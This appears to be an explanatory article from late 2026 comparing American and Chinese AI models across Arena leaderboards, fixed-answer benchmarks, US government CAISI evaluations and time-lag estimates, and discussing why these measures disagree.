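IT之家 warns against comparing scores across boards, but expected win rates allow a rough comparison. Fable 5.2 should win about 60% of decisive votes against Qwen4-Max in web development, and Gemini 4 Carbon should win 56% against Kimi K3 in chat. The two web development leaders had only about 2,000 votes each, so the 60% could be anywhere from 57% to 63%.

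A single release can change the WebDev gap a lot. On 19 June, Claude Fable 5 had 1,654 points and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had 1,593, an American lead of 61 (Arena, 2026). Kimi K3 took first place in July, giving China the lead. By late November, K3 was 22nd, 165 points behind Fable 5.2. Qwen4-Max, by then the best Chinese model, had joined only that week. Without it, the best would have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, 141 points behind Fable 5.2.

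### The agent board

Visitors to Arena's Agent Mode hand over a whole job, such as writing code, researching a question or producing a document. The model can run commands, search the web and write files. Arena (2026) assigns the model at random and records five signals: whether the user marks the task as a success, whether praise outnumbers complaints, how well the model responds to corrections, how well it handles the command line, and whether it tries to use tools that don't exist. For each signal, Arena estimates

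effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome with a model drawn at random

The average of the five effects is the model's "net improvement". Assignment is random, so a model can't score well just because people give it easier jobs. Zero stands for the average model, so Fable 5.2 isn't nearly four times as good as Qwen4-Max just because its score is nearly four times as high. For the same reason, a model's score can fall just because better models arrive.

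The gap was much smaller in August. On 13 August, Claude Opus 5 was first with 12.2%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was 11th with 7.6% (Arena, 2026). Kimi K3 was probably closer to the lead. 0dev's *Kimi K3 (Max) Claims Top Spot Among Open-Weight Models*, an unsigned digest, gives K3 9.75% soon after its release. Arena's August list skips fifth place, but the models in fourth and sixth scored 10.9% and 9.8%. If K3 was fifth, it was between 1.3 and 2.4 points behind the leader.

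Arena changed the scoring twice between August and November. Until 30 September, the correction signal measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena now judges every turn it can. It said the newest frontier models need fewer corrections and the old score had missed this advantage. On 12 October it made a similar change to the command-line signal, which had measured how long a model took to recover from an error and now counts errors per command. Arena said many models' scores had shifted. It announced a further update to the agent method on 18 November, four days before the scores in the table.

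These changes probably widened the gap, because most of the newest frontier models are American, but they don't explain all of it. Around 20 October, after the first two changes, an Arena list of the most cost-efficient models showed Claude Opus 5.5 at 20.4% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.1%. The leading score then rose 7 points when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Arena has promised to recalculate older scores for both signals, which would show how much of the increase since August came from the changes in method.

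As on the text board, one company accounts for much of the gap. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 13.9% in November, only 6.6 points more than Qwen4-Max. Fable 5.2 is also expensive to run. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers only coding sessions, gives it 1,487 points, at a median cost of $33.11 and an hour per task. No Chinese model made the top 15, where the lowest score was 1,229. Tencent's Hy4 scored 1,203 points at $0.55 per task, and no cheaper model with a measured cost scored higher. The cheapest American model that cost more than Hy4, GPT-6.1 Sol at a medium setting, cost $0.80 and scored 29 points higher. The gap between the best models is therefore more than 250 points, but it is much smaller between models that cost less than a dollar per task.

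### Models that chat votes barely separate

Judged by chat votes alone, Anthropic's models barely improved between February and November. On 22 November, Claude Opus 4.6, the American leader in March, had 1,503 points on Arena's text board. Fable 5.2, released nine months after Opus 4.6, had 1,502. Four other Anthropic models from those months, Opus 4.7, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, scored between 1,501 and 1,507.

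The agent board clearly separated some of the same models. In August, Fable 5 had a net improvement of 12.0%, Opus 4.8 had 9.8%, and Opus 4.6 had 6.9%. But Axios reported that Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, ranked below Kimi K3 on the text board. That also puts it well below the older Opus 4.6 on that board.

Scores on the text board can still go higher, since Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 24 points more than Opus 4.6. The more likely explanation is that Anthropic improved its models at long tasks, and that everyday questions rarely need those improvements. Kimi K3's 14-point deficit to Fable 5.2 on the text board is therefore weak evidence of how the two would compare on a day's programming.

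Chinese models don't always do worse on the agent board than on the text board, however. In August, Qwen3.8-Max was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on the agent board, although Opus 4.6 leads it on the text board.

### Tests with fixed answers

Benchmarks test models on sets of tasks with known answers or automatic checks, so the results don't depend on taste. The 2025 AI Index compared the best American and Chinese results on four benchmarks and found that the gaps shrank quickly during 2024.

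| Benchmark | Content | Gap at end of 2023 | Gap at end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 17.5 percentage points | 0.3 |
| MMMU | University-level questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 31.6 | 3.7 |

Chinese models improved a great deal that year, but such gaps also shrink when a test becomes too easy, because two models that both answer nearly every question correctly must have similar scores. Testers then bring in harder tasks, and the gap may widen again.

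The Intelligence Index combines the results of many tests into one score. In July 2026, its publisher, Artificial Analysis (2026), found that Kimi K3 scored 13 points higher than Moonshot's previous model, which put K3 third in the world. In late October, the company added practical software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more unpublished questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 led the revised index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 and ranked 12th, down from fourth on the old version.

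祁, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, thinks the revision was reasonable and may have revealed a gap that older tests had missed. But Kimi also fell in rank because of new competitors. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, the three models that 祁 names ahead of it, all came out in November.

A few weeks before the revision, Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, estimated the gap at about 3%. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the estimate had been 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May, and it fell after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The article doesn't say which test or models the percentages are based on. They can't come from Arena's text board, where the gap was already 2.7% in March. They also fit poorly with the agent board, where V4.1 Flash was 15 points behind the leader in October. Without knowing the test and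 models, readers can't check the 3% or compare it with the 18-point gap on the Intelligence Index.

### US government evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs its own tests of Chinese models. In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, ran the open-weight model on its own servers, and counted each field equally.

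CAISI combines the results with a formula much like Arena's, except that it compares models with tasks instead of with each other. A model's chance of success depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty, and each 400-point increase in that difference multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

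The results for these three models are very different on Arena's text board. In November, Opus 4.6 led DeepSeek V4 Pro there by only 45 points, for an expected win rate of 56%. GPT-5.5 also ranked below Opus 4.6, since OpenAI had no model in the top 15. The results of chat votes and hard tests can therefore differ as much for two American models as for an American and a Chinese one.

CAISI's July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* added a second Chinese model. The scores in the table are percentages, and DeepSeek's hacking score is an estimate based on part of the test.

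| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 44 | 42 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 32 | 39 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 46 | not given |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 81 | 74 | 75 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 90 | 91 |
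| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99 | 96 | 98 |

The American lead is more than 30 points on the first three benchmarks and at most 8 on the rest. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are unpublished, so developers can't have trained on them. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose itself, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6. Unpublished questions can't be the whole explanation, though, because the hacking challenges are public. The science and mathematics scores are also so high that they leave little room for a gap.

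CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

CAISI tested Kimi K3 only on hacking, in a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would get less help with hacking from those models than the scores suggest.

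### The gap in months

Expressing each gap as a time lag makes these measures comparable. On Arena, the lag is the time between the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese model to reach it. Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, had 1,488 points in November. The earliest American release clearly above that score is Opus 4.6, which Epoch AI, a research group, dates to 5 February. The lag is therefore 161 days, or just over five months.

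The length of the lag depends on which American model counts as K3's match. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, eight months before K3, was practically level with it in November 2026, ranking 24th, two places below K3 and no more than about 4 points behind. American models therefore passed K3's level between November 2025 and February 2026, which puts the lag at five to eight months. scaling01 describes this problem in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers to fit a trend line to each country's models. A rough version of that method uses the top American score, which rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,527 in November 2026, or almost 6 points a month. At that rate, a 39-point gap equals between six and seven months of progress, but at the slower pace since March 2026 it equals 13 months.

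These lags measure how long Chinese models took to reach a given level, and the lag behind the top US models can keep growing afterwards. By 22 November, more than nine months after Opus 4.6's release, no Chinese model had matched its score of 1,503 points.

Other measures give similar lags. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, with an average of seven. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), a more recent Epoch estimate, gives a shorter lag of four months, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones from January to May 2026, whatever their country. CAISI thinks the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in June. If the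 best open-weight models in Epoch's comparison were also Chinese, China's lag on Epoch's index was about four months at most.

### Why the measures disagree

The gap in months varies less from measure to measure than the difference in performance does. In chat, half a year of progress changes the outcome of a few votes in a hundred, but on PortBench or a simulated network attack, the same progress can separate a model that usually succeeds from one that usually fails.

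One explanation is that chat votes don't reflect a US lead in long, difficult work. Old and new Claude models have nearly identical scores, which supports this explanation because both are American, so a difference between countries can't be the cause.

Another is that the newer tests reward what American companies have concentrated on, especially programming and work with tools. The choice of fields affects the size of the gap. On CAISI's five science and mathematics benchmarks, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by an average of only 3 percentage points. The set-up also affects scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Arena's new agent scoring and Artificial Analysis's new tests also came out within a month of each other, and both emphasise work at which the latest American models are strong.

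The second explanation probably accounts for part of the gap's size, but not for its existence. Kimi K3 led the WebDev board in July and came close to the top of the agent board, so American models don't automatically do better on tests of practical work. DeepSeek V4 Pro also trailed by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, whose abstract puzzles have little to do with any company's commercial speciality.
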